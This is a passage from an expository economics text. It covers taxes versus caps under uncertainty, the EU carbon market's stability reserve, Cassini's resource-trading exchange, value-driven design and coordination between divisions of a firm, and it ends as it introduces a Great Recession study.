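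Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula only because u and v are independent. If they are correlated, the last term in step 4 stays, and we must subtract their covariance, divided by C″, from Δ. Suppose v is 1 whenever u is 2, and −1 whenever u is −2. The covariance is 2, so the tax's advantage of 0.5 in the first row becomes a disadvantage of 0.5. Costs and benefits could rise together like this on hot, still days, if heavy demand for electricity makes cuts expensive just when smog does most harm. The tax would then let firms cut less on the days when cuts are most valuable. For this reason, Robert Stavins argued in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996) that economists had been too quick to ignore uncertainty about benefits. A negative correlation favours the tax.

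For carbon dioxide, the formula favours a tax. The gas builds up over decades, so a tonne does about as much harm in a year of high emissions as in a year of low ones, and B″ for a single year's emissions is close to zero. The European Union nevertheless chose a cap. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, give a political reason: EU governments can adopt a cap by majority vote, whereas a common carbon tax needs all of them to agree. A cap also matches governments' climate targets, which are stated as quantities.

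### Trading and price limits

Separate quotas for several firms waste money whenever the firms' costs differ. Suppose the firm in the example is replaced by two firms half its size, each with an independent shock and a quota of 5 tonnes. If one firm's shock is 2 and the other's is −2, the last tonne costs €22 in the first firm and €18 in the second. If the government lets them trade permits, the second firm cuts half a tonne more and the first half a tonne less, which saves €1 and leaves the total cut at 10 tonnes. When their shocks are the same, as they are half the time, neither firm gains by trading, so trading saves €0.50 on average.

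A tax of €20 would divide the work between the firms in the same way, but it would also let the total change when both firms' shocks go in the same direction. If B″ is −3, the tax does better than separate quotas by €0.25 on average, although it did worse than a quota when there was one firm. Trading under a cap does better than the tax by the same €0.25. As Weitzman noted, trading makes the two firms behave like one firm with a pooled cost curve, so the original comparison of slopes applies.

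Trading works less well when it matters who emits. For example, a tonne of soot does more harm beside a school than over the sea. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, and that trading is never the best instrument if the benefits of controlling each good are independent. This objection hardly applies to carbon dioxide, because it mixes through the atmosphere.

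Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed combining the two instruments in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976). The government issues a fixed number of permits, charges a fixed fee for emissions beyond them and pays a smaller fixed subsidy for each permit that firms leave unused. The fee is a ceiling on the permit price and the subsidy is a floor. If the two are equal, the scheme is a tax, and if they are so far apart that the price never reaches either, it is a cap. A government that sets the fee and subsidy well can therefore do at least as well as it would with a tax or a cap alone.

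In the one-firm example with B″ at −1, a cap alone would make the permit price €22 or €18, depending on the shock. Adding a price ceiling of €20.67 and a floor of €19.33 would produce exactly the best cuts, 9.33 and 10.67 tonnes. This would improve on the cap alone by €0.67, compared with €0.50 for the tax. If B″ is −3, the best limits are further apart, at €21.20 and €18.80. The match is exact because the example has only two possible shocks. With many possible shocks, two limits can only approximate the best response.

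The EU's second carbon market, which will cover road transport and the heating of buildings, is due to open in 2028 with a softer price ceiling. If the price goes above €45 a tonne, in 2020 prices, the EU will release 40 million extra permits, twice as many as under the earlier rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*. The price can still keep rising after that, because the number of extra permits is limited.

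### The Market Stability Reserve

The EU's main carbon market opened in 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry, flights and, since 2024, shipping. Firms may save permits for later years. From 2008 a recession reduced firms' need for permits while international credits added to the supply, and by 2012 the price had fallen below €10 a tonne. The cap still limited emissions, but firms had little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

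In 2015 the EU agreed on a revision rule, the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. Every year the European Commission calculates the surplus, meaning the permits that firms could still use and haven't. It then changes the number of permits it auctions over the twelve months from September. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the rule in force:

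| Surplus | Change in permits for auction |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Move 24% of the surplus into the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Move the excess over 833 million into the reserve |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Release 100 million from the reserve |

The 1,096 million threshold is the point where 24 per cent of the surplus equals the excess over 833 million, so the amount withdrawn changes smoothly there. Without the middle band, the withdrawal would jump from zero to about 200 million permits as the surplus passed 833 million. There is still a jump at the lower end, where the Commission releases no permits if the surplus is 401 million but releases 100 million if it is 399 million.

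The surplus at the end of 2025 was 1,023 million permits, so 190 million will go into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027. During 2025 the surplus fell by 125 million while the Commission moved 270 million permits into the reserve. If firms had behaved the same way without the reserve, the surplus would have grown.

At first the reserve only postponed the sale of permits, so the total that firms could emit over the years stayed the same, and Gerlagh and colleagues report that the reserve failed to raise the price. A 2018 reform therefore provided for cancelling part of the reserve from 2023. Since 2024 the EU has cancelled all permits in the reserve above 400 million. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026) puts the total cancelled at 3.2 billion. If firms would eventually have used those permits, cancelling them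 prevents about two years of emissions at the average rate for 2013 to 2025.

The reserve's effect on the price is harder to measure than its effect on the surplus. Gerlagh and colleagues fitted their model to the price rise that followed the reserve's introduction, but firms were also preparing for stricter climate policy in those years, so the reserve may not have caused all of the rise.

### How foresight weakens the reserve

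Under a fixed cap, extra efforts to cut emissions may not lower the total. If Germany closes a coal plant, others can use the plant's permits, and total emissions do not change. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Cancellation weakens the effect because some of the plant's unused permits end up in the reserve and are cancelled. *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino, 2018) estimated that cutting a tonne in 2018 would lower total emissions over time by 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes.

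The range is wide because the effect depends on how long the saved permit counts towards the surplus. While the surplus stays above the top threshold, an extra unused permit adds 0.24 of a permit to the first year's withdrawal, and the remaining 0.76 counts towards the surplus again the next year. Ignoring any change in price, the withdrawals total 42 per cent of a permit after two years and 75 per cent after five.

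If firms expect a future policy to reduce the need for permits, they save fewer and emit more now. The surplus shrinks, so fewer permits enter the reserve and the EU cancels fewer. Gerlagh and colleagues show with a two-period model that total emissions can end up higher than if nobody had announced the policy.

For a version with numbers, suppose the government issues 100 permits in period 1 and plans to issue 40 in period 2. In each period firms emit 80 minus the permit price. They can save permits, and without interest the price has to be the same in both periods, since traders would otherwise buy in one and sell in the other. The government reduces the second issue by half the number of permits that firms save. (Half is more than the EU's 24 per cent, but it keeps the numbers whole.)

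| Policy | Price | Emissions in period 1 | Emissions in period 2 | Saved | Cancelled | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Demand falls by 6 in period 1 | 18 | 56 | 62 | 44 | 22 | 118 |
| Demand falls by 6 in period 2, announced in period 1 | 16 | 64 | 58 | 36 | 18 | 122 |

An immediate cut of 6 lowers the total by 2, but the same cut announced a period ahead raises it by 2. If the later cut came as a surprise, firms would already have saved 40 permits and the total would stay at 120. In the last row, permits have become less valuable, which is a reason to issue fewer. But the rule responds only to savings, so it cancels fewer permits when firms save fewer. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2019) proved in *Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox* that for any cap that adjusts only to quantities, some fall in demand will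 raise total emissions.

They don't conclude that adjustable caps are a mistake. One remedy is to withdraw permits whenever a government announces a policy that will reduce demand. If the government in the example also issues 6 fewer permits in period 2, the price stays at 20 and total emissions fall by the full 6, to 114. Germany has voluntarily cancelled permits after plant closures, though only 514,000 have been withheld from auction for this reason, according to the Commission's figures.

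The other remedy is to make supply depend on the price. Suppose the government drops the rule about savings, starts from a total of 120 permits and issues one fewer for every €1 by which the price falls below €20. Cutting demand by 6 then lowers the price to €18 and total emissions to 118, whichever period the cut comes in and whether or not firms expect it. In a University of Hamburg interview, *Emissions trading* (2018), Perino called the new rules far too complicated and suggested a minimum price, followed by a direct link between the price and the number of permits. The EU has avoided both in its main market. *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026) explains that the reserve's designers did not take equilibrium prices into account because they wanted the market to set them.

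The perverse result also lasts only while the surplus is large enough to trigger withdrawals, and S&P Global reported in July 2026 that the surplus was likely to be below 833 million allowances by 2028 in any case. Between 400 and 833 million, a small change in savings does not change the supply of allowances, so the plain waterbed effect returns. The estimates of how far announced policies raise emissions come from simulations, since nobody can observe what firms would have saved without the announcement.

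### Revising the revision rule

The EU keeps changing the reserve. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits, so that more would be available if they become scarce after the mid-2030s. Parliament wanted to keep cancelling them but raise the threshold for cancellation from 400 million permits to 650 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*. The member states wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then cancel permits above 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). In October, Parliament and the member states agreed on a threshold of 700 million. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, which left only the Council's formal adoption, according to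 Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*.

The new threshold will matter almost at once. The reserve held 400 million permits at the start of 2026, and the scheduled withdrawals should bring it to about 647 million by the end of the year. The EU would then cancel about 247 million permits under the old threshold but none under the new one, so all of them could return to the market later. An extra cut in emissions today is therefore more likely to postpone emissions than to prevent them.

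A larger revision is under negotiation. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) describes a plan to halve the withdrawal rate to 12 per cent from 2028, lower all thresholds by 4 per cent a year from 2029, and replace the jump at 400 million with a gradual release. One analyst told S&P Global that the market had already largely priced in the lower withdrawal rate, two years before it could take effect.

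This kind of foresight can also help a government. When firms can save permits, today's price depends on the price, and therefore the cap, that they expect later. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, show that a government can use this to reach the best outcome in every period through a series of revised caps, which it could not do with a tax that stays fixed between revisions. In Weitzman's model in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, however, firms learn their future costs two periods before the regulator does, and either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always works better than letting firms save and borrow permits.

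Pizer and Prest's result depends on the government revising the cap to maximise the net benefit to society, and on firms expecting it to do so. Negotiators reached the threshold of 700 million from opening bids of 650 and 800 million, so it is hard to see it as a revision of that kind.

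## Mass and power budgets on the Cassini spacecraft

Spacecraft designers also work under caps, and they cannot relax all of them by negotiation, because a rocket can lift only so much. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian Space Agency launched the Cassini spacecraft towards Saturn in October 1997. Gibbs noted in *Cassini spacecraft design* (1996) that its designers also had to meet a cost cap and a fixed schedule. According to ESA's *Instruments*, Cassini carried 18 scientific instruments, 12 on the orbiter and 6 on Huygens, a probe that descended to Saturn's moon Titan. The orbiter's plasma spectrometer, which measured charged particles, had a mass of 12.5 kg, drew 14.5 watts and produced 8 kilobits of data per second, leaving less mass, power and data capacity for the other instruments.

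### Allocations and reserves

Engineers usually turn a spacecraft's limits into local constraints by giving each instrument team an allocation of mass, power, data rate and money. The team can design whatever it likes within that allocation. Early estimates are often too low, so the project keeps some of each resource unassigned as a margin or reserve. *Optimization of Space System Development Resources* (Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2011) describes the usual routine, in which the programme manager and the lead engineer make the first allocation by expert judgement, and a review board later gives some of the reserve to teams that need more. The allocations can therefore adapt, but only through central decisions.

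Teams also subdivide their own shares. In October 1994, the team behind Cassini's magnetospheric imaging instrument had separate mass estimates for its sensors, main electronics and connecting cables, and growth limits for its subsystems, according to Jaskulek's *Historical MIMI Memos and Notes* (1994).

Wessen and Porter (2013), in *Bidding your way to the Launch Pad*, explain that this routine leads teams to inflate their requests because they expect to get less than they ask for. The manager can't tell padding from need and tends to cut every request by the same percentage. Suppose two teams each need 10 kg and the manager has 18 kg. If one asks for 10 kg and the other for 14 kg, a 25 per cent cut leaves the honest team with 7.5 kg and the other with 10.5 kg, more than it needs. A team that dislikes the result can appeal at almost no risk, since losing leaves it no worse off.

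Once work begins, teams also have a reason to hide what they don't use. Dennis Matson, Cassini's project scientist, points out in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (2011) that a manager who is short of reserve may seize any surplus a team reveals. A team does better to declare trouble early, because the reserve may be empty if it struggles on before asking for help. Robin Hanson, an economist who ran Cassini's alternative to this system while a doctoral student, similarly complained in *Re: JPL: Cassini Mission Status* (1999) that the reserve goes at the last minute to whoever seems most desperate.

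Hidden margins waste resources even when the total would have fitted. Suppose two teams are allotted 50 kg each, and their designs come out at 46 kg and 54 kg, exactly 100 kg together. If the first team doesn't report its spare 4 kg, the manager sees only the overrun and has to take 4 kg from the reserve. Soviet factory managers concealed spare capacity for much the same reason.

### Trading kilograms for watts

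NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed Cassini, asked economists at the California Institute of Technology for help. In *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994) attributed the difficulty to information that each team held locally and could gain by misstating. The economists' solution was a computerised exchange in which the teams could trade their allocations.

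According to Matson, the project negotiated a delivery contract with the lead scientist of each instrument, and experts reviewed whether the team could meet it. The project then gave the teams the entire payload margin, about 15 per cent, instead of keeping it in a central reserve. The teams could trade funding for particular budget years, mass, power and data rate. Under the contracts, any instrument delivered on time and within its limits would fly.

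A team made an offer by stating how much of one resource it wanted and how much of another it would give. If nobody accepted, it could offer more or ask for less. A broker and a computer program also searched for exchanges among three or four teams. Suppose team A has 2 kg to spare and needs 3 watts, team B needs 2 kg and can pay $200,000, and team C can give up 3 watts for $200,000. No two of them can make a deal, but all three get what they want if A gives its mass to B, B pays C, and C gives its power to A.

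The project manager, the project scientist and the payload manager could each veto a trade. This was sensible because a trade can harm an instrument whose team had no part in it, for instance by upsetting the balance of the spacecraft. A trade was final once it had gone through.

The total of each resource stayed fixed, as in trading under an emissions cap, but each team's share could change. Teams could now gain by revealing a surplus, because they could sell spare mass and power that would be worthless to them after launch. A team with more money than it needed in one year could lend the excess at interest. NASA Spinoff's *Automated Pollution Control* (1997) reports that a firm later modelled an exchange for Southern California's pollution credits on the Cassini exchange.

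Even with the exchange, teams had a reason to exaggerate their needs before the first allocation, because a team that secured 5 kg too many could sell the excess later. Negotiations and expert reviews were the only checks on this. Wessen and Porter acknowledge a similar problem in markets where managers give teams tokens to bid with. They think settling one dispute about the starting shares is better than settling a long series of disputes about resources later.

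### Results without a comparison group

Wessen and Porter report that the cost of the instruments stayed within 1 per cent of initial estimates and that their mass ended 7 per cent below what investigators first proposed. Kosmann and colleagues give cost growth of 0.9 per cent and the same fall in mass, and say that every instrument in the exchange was finished on time. The accounts may not cover exactly the same payload, since Kosmann and colleagues count eleven instruments, Wessen and Porter count twelve teams, and Matson describes the rules as covering all 18.

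The fall in mass is less impressive if the initial allocation was generous, because Kosmann and colleagues measure growth from that figure. If the allocation included a 15 per cent margin, a payload 7 per cent below it was still about 7 per cent heavier than the estimates without margin (1.15 × 0.93 ≈ 1.07). Any padding in the teams' first proposals would also account for part of the fall.

The cost result is harder to dismiss. In a later article, also called *Optimization of space system development resources*, Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi found that costs grew by an average of 73.77 per cent across 26 sets of NASA instruments whose managers had reallocated resources by expert judgement. For the only two sets whose teams had bartered, those of Cassini and the Earth-observing satellite Terra, costs fell by an average of 1.55 per cent. If Cassini's costs grew by 0.9 per cent, Terra's must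 have fallen by about 4 per cent.

Kosmann and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but the two projects were not chosen at random. Managers willing to try an exchange may also have been better at controlling costs in other ways. The usual rate of growth also depends on which projects are counted. Kosmann and colleagues' earlier paper cites average overruns of 121 per cent for eight space missions developed in the 1980s and 27 per cent for 40 development programmes. Cassini did far better than either average, but its apparent benefit is 120 percentage points when measured against the first and 26 against the second.

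Kosmann and colleagues also simulated 300 projects that used barter, and the projects' costs fell by an average of 3.4 per cent. They had checked the simulation against Cassini, so it adds little independent evidence about other projects.

Even a reliable estimate of Cassini's advantage would not isolate the effect of trading, because the project also gave away its reserve at the start and promised a flight to every team that met its contract. A team that expects no extra help may economise without trading. Cost and mass figures also do not show whether a team stayed within its limits by accepting a less capable instrument, which could have reduced the mission's scientific return.

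### Why few missions copied it

Terra is the only later mission known to have used the method for its instruments. Wessen and Porter call the results extremely positive, though their source is a telephone conversation with the manager responsible for accommodating the instruments. They also report that two planned missions to the outer planets intended to use an exchange. They name one, the Jupiter Europa Orbiter, which NASA never built. In 2020, Hammel's *Lessons learned from (and since) the Voyager 2 flybys of Uranus and Neptune* still described Cassini's exchange as a past experiment that a future mission might revisit.

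Some of the reasons had little to do with the method. Wessen and Porter mention one project that NASA cancelled after losing an earlier spacecraft, and others that lost priority. In other cases, managers decided the time was not right, and people who were good at working the existing system had little desire to replace it. A 1991 scheme for sharing time on the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft never got beyond experiments, according to Wessen's *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems* (2002).

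Managers also had good reason to be cautious about markets. Banks, Ledyard and Porter (1989), in *Allocating Uncertain and Unresponsive Resources*, had used laboratory experiments to test ways of sharing scarce resources. Ordinary markets did no better than administrative procedures, and both were only 60 to 65 per cent efficient. Two new mechanisms with computer-assisted coordination did significantly better. Ledyard and colleagues also found that different exchange rules produced different results, so a manager couldn't assume that any given market would work.

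Giving away the whole reserve is risky when teams' problems have a common cause. If a new radiation estimate forces every team to add shielding, every team will want to buy mass and none will be able to sell. The exchange can only move mass between teams, whereas a manager who had kept a reserve would at least have some to hand out.

An exchange may also suit instruments better than the rest of a spacecraft. Kosmann and colleagues treat instrument teams as independent traders and the teams building the spacecraft itself as dependent ones. A camera can still work if the spectrometer beside it is made lighter, but if the power system's team sells mass and fits a smaller battery, every instrument may suffer. By the time of their later article, nobody had tried using barter to build a whole spacecraft.

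### Requirements that give no credit

Cassini's exchange dealt with one weakness of a fixed allocation, which is that a team gains nothing by using less than its share. Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth made a more general criticism in *Value-Driven Design* (2011). Engineers get no credit for exceeding a requirement, and they sometimes have to spend more to meet it than the improvement is worth. Collopy and Hollingsworth proposed giving each team an objective function instead, a formula that scores a design by its contribution to the value of the whole product.

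A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, illustrates the contrast with a car transmission. It might be required to cost less than $700 to make, last more than 200,000 miles and transmit power with more than 99 per cent efficiency. A transmission that costs $705 and lasts 400,000 miles fails, while one that costs $699 and lasts 200,001 miles passes. A score that combines cost, lifespan and efficiency could rank the first one higher.

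Suppose that a spacecraft's antenna and battery are each 5 kg over their allocations. Engineers can save at most 8 kg in the antenna, at $20,000 per kilogram, while saving a kilogram in the battery costs $100,000. A kilogram saved anywhere is worth $50,000 to the mission, perhaps because the spacecraft can carry more fuel.

| Method | Saved in antenna | Saved in battery | Cost | Value minus cost |
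|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requirements | 5 kg | 5 kg | $600,000 | −$100,000 |
| Requirements with trading | 8 kg | 2 kg | $360,000 | $140,000 |
| Score of $50,000 per kilogram | 8 kg | 0 kg | $160,000 | $240,000 |

Under separate requirements, the antenna team stops after saving 5 kg, although it could save 3 more for $20,000 each, and the battery team spends $100,000 to save each kilogram, twice what a kilogram is worth. If the teams can trade, the battery team can buy 3 kg of the antenna team's allocation at any price between $20,000 and $100,000 per kilogram. The antenna team then saves the extra 3 kg, and both teams gain. But trading doesn't change the total mass the teams must save, so the battery team still has to save 2 kg at a loss. With a score instead of a requirement, it could leave those 2 kg unsaved.

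The score is reliable only if the value used to calculate it is right. If the rocket cannot take off until the spacecraft is 10 kg lighter, the result in the last row of the table is a failure and trading gives the best result. The shadow price of mass would then be $100,000, the cost of removing another kilogram from the battery. As with plant 2 in the steel example, the battery's engineers could not work out how much to save from that price alone.

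Agreeing on a value can be difficult even without such a limit. Ross, O'Neill and colleagues (2010) warn in *Aligning Perspectives and Methods for Value-Driven Design* that "value" has several meanings and that a method of measuring it may rest on assumptions that do not hold. A scientist and a budget officer could easily disagree about what an extra watt is worth to a mission to Saturn. Teams using the exchange avoided that argument because each only had to decide whether a trade was good for its own instrument.

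### What requirements are good for

A requirement is easy to check. An inspector can weigh a battery to see whether it is under 45 kg. Requirements therefore suit contracts, because the supplier knows when the job is finished and the customer knows when to refuse delivery. A contract based on a score needs a payment formula, and the supplier can game any attribute that the formula values too highly.

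Requirements also let teams work in parallel. Mass limits that add up to what the rocket can lift are a sound decomposition, so the teams don't need to discuss the total again. The engineers designing the frame can start at once because they know the heaviest battery it must hold. If the battery's mass depends on a score instead of a fixed limit, the frame engineers have to wait for the battery's design or build a frame strong enough for anything the battery team might choose. Trading brings back some of this uncertainty, although Cassini's rule that trades were final limited it.

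The customer can get these advantages without fixing every part's share. *A customer oriented approach to optimizing suballocations of system requirements* recommends deriving the requirements for an aircraft's parts traceably from those for the whole, but advises customers against writing the derived figures into the contract, because doing so comes close to dictating the design. A customer can insist on a range and a payload for the aircraft while leaving the contractor free to move 10 kg of the mass budget from the wing to the landing gear.

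Engineers can also use both methods together. *Models for value driven engineering design* argues that value models can stop teams from settling for a design close to the existing one just because it meets the requirements, but it says the methods are still at an early stage. *Value driven design revisited* (2019) notes that advocates of these methods have proposed them either to supplement traditional engineering methods or to replace them. For a spacecraft, supplementing seems easier to defend. A firm limit on total mass keeps the spacecraft light enough to launch, and below that limit a score can show the antenna's engineers that a sixth kilogram is still worth saving.

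## Coordination between two divisions of a firm

Mass limits on a spacecraft are easy to divide because masses add up, but decisions inside a firm can affect each other in ways that can't be added into a single total. If a carmaker's European and Asian divisions each design a car for local buyers, both sell more cars, but the firm saves money when the two designs share parts. The better each design suits its own market, the fewer parts they can share.

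Suppose that, on some scale such as the size of the car, local buyers would like a design of 1 in the first division and −1 in the second. The divisions choose designs d₁ and d₂, and the firm loses

(d₁ − 1)² + (d₂ + 1)² + 2δ(d₁ − d₂)²

compared with a world in which both designs suit their markets and match each other. The first two terms are the cost of a poor local fit, the third is the cost of having different designs, and δ measures how much coordination matters relative to fit.

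| δ | Both designs at 0 | Each division's local ideal | Best compromise | Loss from the best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 1.6 |

With a common design of 0, the firm loses 2 whatever δ is. If each division chooses only for its own market, the firm loses 8δ, which is more than 2 when δ is above 0.25. The best compromise loses less than either, but to find it someone has to know what buyers want in both markets. If buyers in both markets wanted 1, the firm would lose nothing by setting both designs to 1, but it would still lose 2 under a rule that fixed both at 0.

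Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, asked who should make the two decisions when only the manager of each division knows its local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂. Under centralisation, the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, the managers report to each other and then each makes one decision. A manager gives weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, so λ is 0.5 for an impartial manager and 1 for an entirely selfish one.

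If both managers knew both conditions, selfishness would do little harm. With δ at 1, two entirely selfish managers would choose 1/3 and −1/3, for a total loss of 1.78 instead of 1.6. But they depend on each other's reports, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

### Why managers exaggerate

In one example, both managers are entirely selfish and δ is 1. Manager 1's buyers want a design of 1, and manager 2's want 0, which is the average and what everyone expects. If manager 1 reports honestly and headquarters believes it, headquarters chooses 0.6 for division 1 and 0.4 for division 2, and division 1 loses 0.20. If manager 1 could convince headquarters that division 1's buyers wanted 1.5, headquarters would choose 0.9 and 0.6. Division 1 would lose only 0.10, but the firm's total loss would rise from 0.40 to 0.55.

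The more coordination matters, the more similar headquarters makes the two designs, and the more a manager has to exaggerate to get a design that suits local buyers. When the managers communicate with each other instead, they need to exaggerate less as coordination matters more. Manager 1 would like manager 2 to choose 1 as well, since division 1 could then have its ideal design and a perfect match. If δ is small, manager 2 hardly cares about matching, so manager 1 would have to make an absurd claim to achieve this, but a smaller exaggeration is enough as δ grows and manager 2 cares more about matching.

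| δ | What manager 1 would like headquarters to believe | What manager 1 would like manager 2 to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 2.1 |

The true figure is 1 in every row. Listeners know about these incentives, so they don't take precise claims at face value. Economists call such reports cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them. Alonso and colleagues prove that a manager can credibly report only a range, and that the ranges get wider as conditions get further from the average. If θ can lie between −1 and 1 and δ is 1, a selfish manager's highest credible report to headquarters conveys only that θ is between 0.27 and 1. The highest credible report to the other manager conveys only that θ is between 0.10 and 1.

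If a manager whose true figure is 1 would like the listener to believe 1 + b, the reports fail to convey a share b/(3 + 4b) of the variance in local conditions. As δ, the importance of coordination, increases from 0.1 to 10, this share rises from 3 to 14 per cent when selfish managers report to headquarters and falls from 23 to 15 per cent when they report to each other. Headquarters always gets better information than the managers get from each other, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as δ increases.

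### When local decisions win

Headquarters is better at coordinating the two designs, while the managers are better at fitting them to local conditions, which they observe directly. The expected losses below come from the paper's formulas, scaled so that a fixed rule setting both designs at 0, whatever the local conditions, has an expected loss of 100.

| λ | δ | Loss if headquarters decides | Loss if the managers decide |
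|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 51.354 | 51.346 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 46.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 55.8 | 57.2 |

With λ at 0.6, the managers do better in every row. Alonso and colleagues prove that this holds for any δ above zero when λ is above 0.5 and below 17/28 (about 0.61). A manager with a λ of 17/28 cares about their own division's profit about 1.5 times as much as the other's. Decentralisation also does better with more selfish managers if δ is small enough. Headquarters does better only when the managers are quite selfish and coordination matters quite a lot.

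A strong need for coordination is therefore not enough to justify centralising, and it gives little reason to decentralise either. When δ is 10 and λ is 0.6, the losses under the two structures differ by less than 0.01. Under both, the two divisions' designs end up close to the average of the managers' reports, and the reports are almost equally informative. A few extra meetings could easily cost more than the difference. Both structures do far better than the fixed rule, although the calculation assumes that reporting is free.

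The result for large δ also relies on the two divisions being alike and deciding at the same time. If one manager decides first, that manager can stick close to the local ideal, knowing that the other will have to adjust. Headquarters then does better than the managers if they have any bias, provided δ is large enough. The same is true if one division is bigger or depends more on coordination. Even in these cases, at any given δ, managers who are close enough to impartial do better than headquarters, unless the divisions differ too much in size.

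Another assumption is that headquarters can't commit to a formula for responding to reports. If it could, a centralised firm would always do at least as well as a decentralised one, because it could choose a formula that made honesty worthwhile. Such a commitment would be hard to keep, because once headquarters had an honest report, it would be tempted to compromise more than it had promised, much as Soviet planners were tempted to raise a target after a good year.

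Alonso and colleagues illustrate the role of incentives with General Motors. Before 1918, contracts gave its division managers a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how much the company earned as a whole. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, left the divisions in charge of their own operations but set up committees where their managers could exchange information. The company also introduced a bonus plan that rewarded contributions to the whole corporation as well as to the division. Similarly, after BP split its exploration business into almost 50 semi-autonomous units in the 1990s, it set up peer groups for the heads of the units and began to consider help given to other units when deciding promotions.

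These cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, and both companies changed communication and incentives at the same time. Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that tested their predictions. They suggested testing them in an industry where a new technology makes coordination more valuable. Firms whose managers are paid mainly for their own division's results should then be more likely to centralise.

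### Coordinating before or after the surprise

A firm can also coordinate without reports if everyone sticks to a plan. In *Adaptive Organizations*, Dessein and Santos (2006) compared this with letting people depart from the plan and tell each other about it. They assumed, as team theory does, that everyone shares the firm's goal, so the only obstacle is that messages may not get through.

In their model, a firm has n tasks and gives each employee t of them. An employee sees the local conditions for their own tasks and decides how far to depart from the plan. The other tasks have to match that choice. An employee can match the tasks in their own job perfectly, but a message to anyone else gets through only with probability p. The best policy is to follow a local surprise by the fraction

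φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − p))

where φ is the importance of local fit and β the importance of coordination. A fraction of 0 means following the plan rigidly, and 1 means adapting completely.

Suppose there are 12 tasks, φ and β are both 1, and no messages get through. The fraction is 1/12, or 8 per cent, with one task per employee, 14 per cent with six, and 100 per cent with all twelve, so most of the increase comes after six tasks. Better communication also raises the fraction most when communication is already good. With one task per employee, raising p from 0 to 0.5 takes the fraction from 8 to 15 per cent, while raising p from 0.9 to 1 takes it from 48 to 100 per cent.

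The benefit from using local information is proportional to this fraction, so partial measures achieve little. Broad jobs also have a drawback, because people usually work faster when they specialise. If each task added to a job causes the same loss, the best choice in this example is always one task or all twelve. Dessein and Santos conclude that firms tend either to give people narrow jobs, follow a set plan and communicate little, or to give them broad jobs, adapt freely and communicate a great deal. This tendency weakens if the loss from broadening jobs rises steeply.

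This leads to some unexpected predictions. When tasks become more interdependent, a firm may make jobs narrower and stop adapting, as on an assembly line, where tightly scripted movements keep workers coordinated. Easier communication can make jobs broader, because it makes adapting worthwhile. Adapting without communicating can fail badly. Dessein and Santos cite an account of camera design at Kodak in which separate groups worked on the parts at the same time and improved them without telling each other. The parts usually didn't fit together at the end.

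They also cite Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig's 1976 study of 197 work units in an employment agency. Units with uncertain tasks relied heavily on meetings, while units with predictable tasks relied on rules and procedures. This matches the prediction, but it doesn't show that units using the other method would have performed worse.

A single firm can also use both methods. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) models a firm whose members have limited attention. The best organisation in this model coordinates only a few tasks through communication, while the rest follow the plan. For example, a carmaker might let its engine designers adapt and keep everyone informed about the engine, but settle the design of the door handles at the start.

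More recent models include delay and network size. *Adaptive Organizations* and the two-division model leave out the time it takes to gather information. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) points out that a synchronised picture covering more of the organisation can improve coordination but is older by the time it arrives. *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025) models monitoring in a network where one member's effort encourages others'. Decentralised monitoring works better in small networks, but beyond a certain size centralised monitoring works better, even if it is intrinsically more expensive.

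*Conformity* (2025) used simulations to test whether managers who were willing to conform to each other's choices could have both local freedom and coordination. Decentralisation still improved performance, but it made interdependent units less synchronised, so conformity did not remove the trade-off.

### Decentralised firms in the Great Recession

During the depression of 1920–21, one manager at the chemical company DuPont wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to deal with the crisis. Another, who eventually prevailed, wanted to give the product divisions more freedom to adjust. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) tell this story in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* before using the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis to test the two views.

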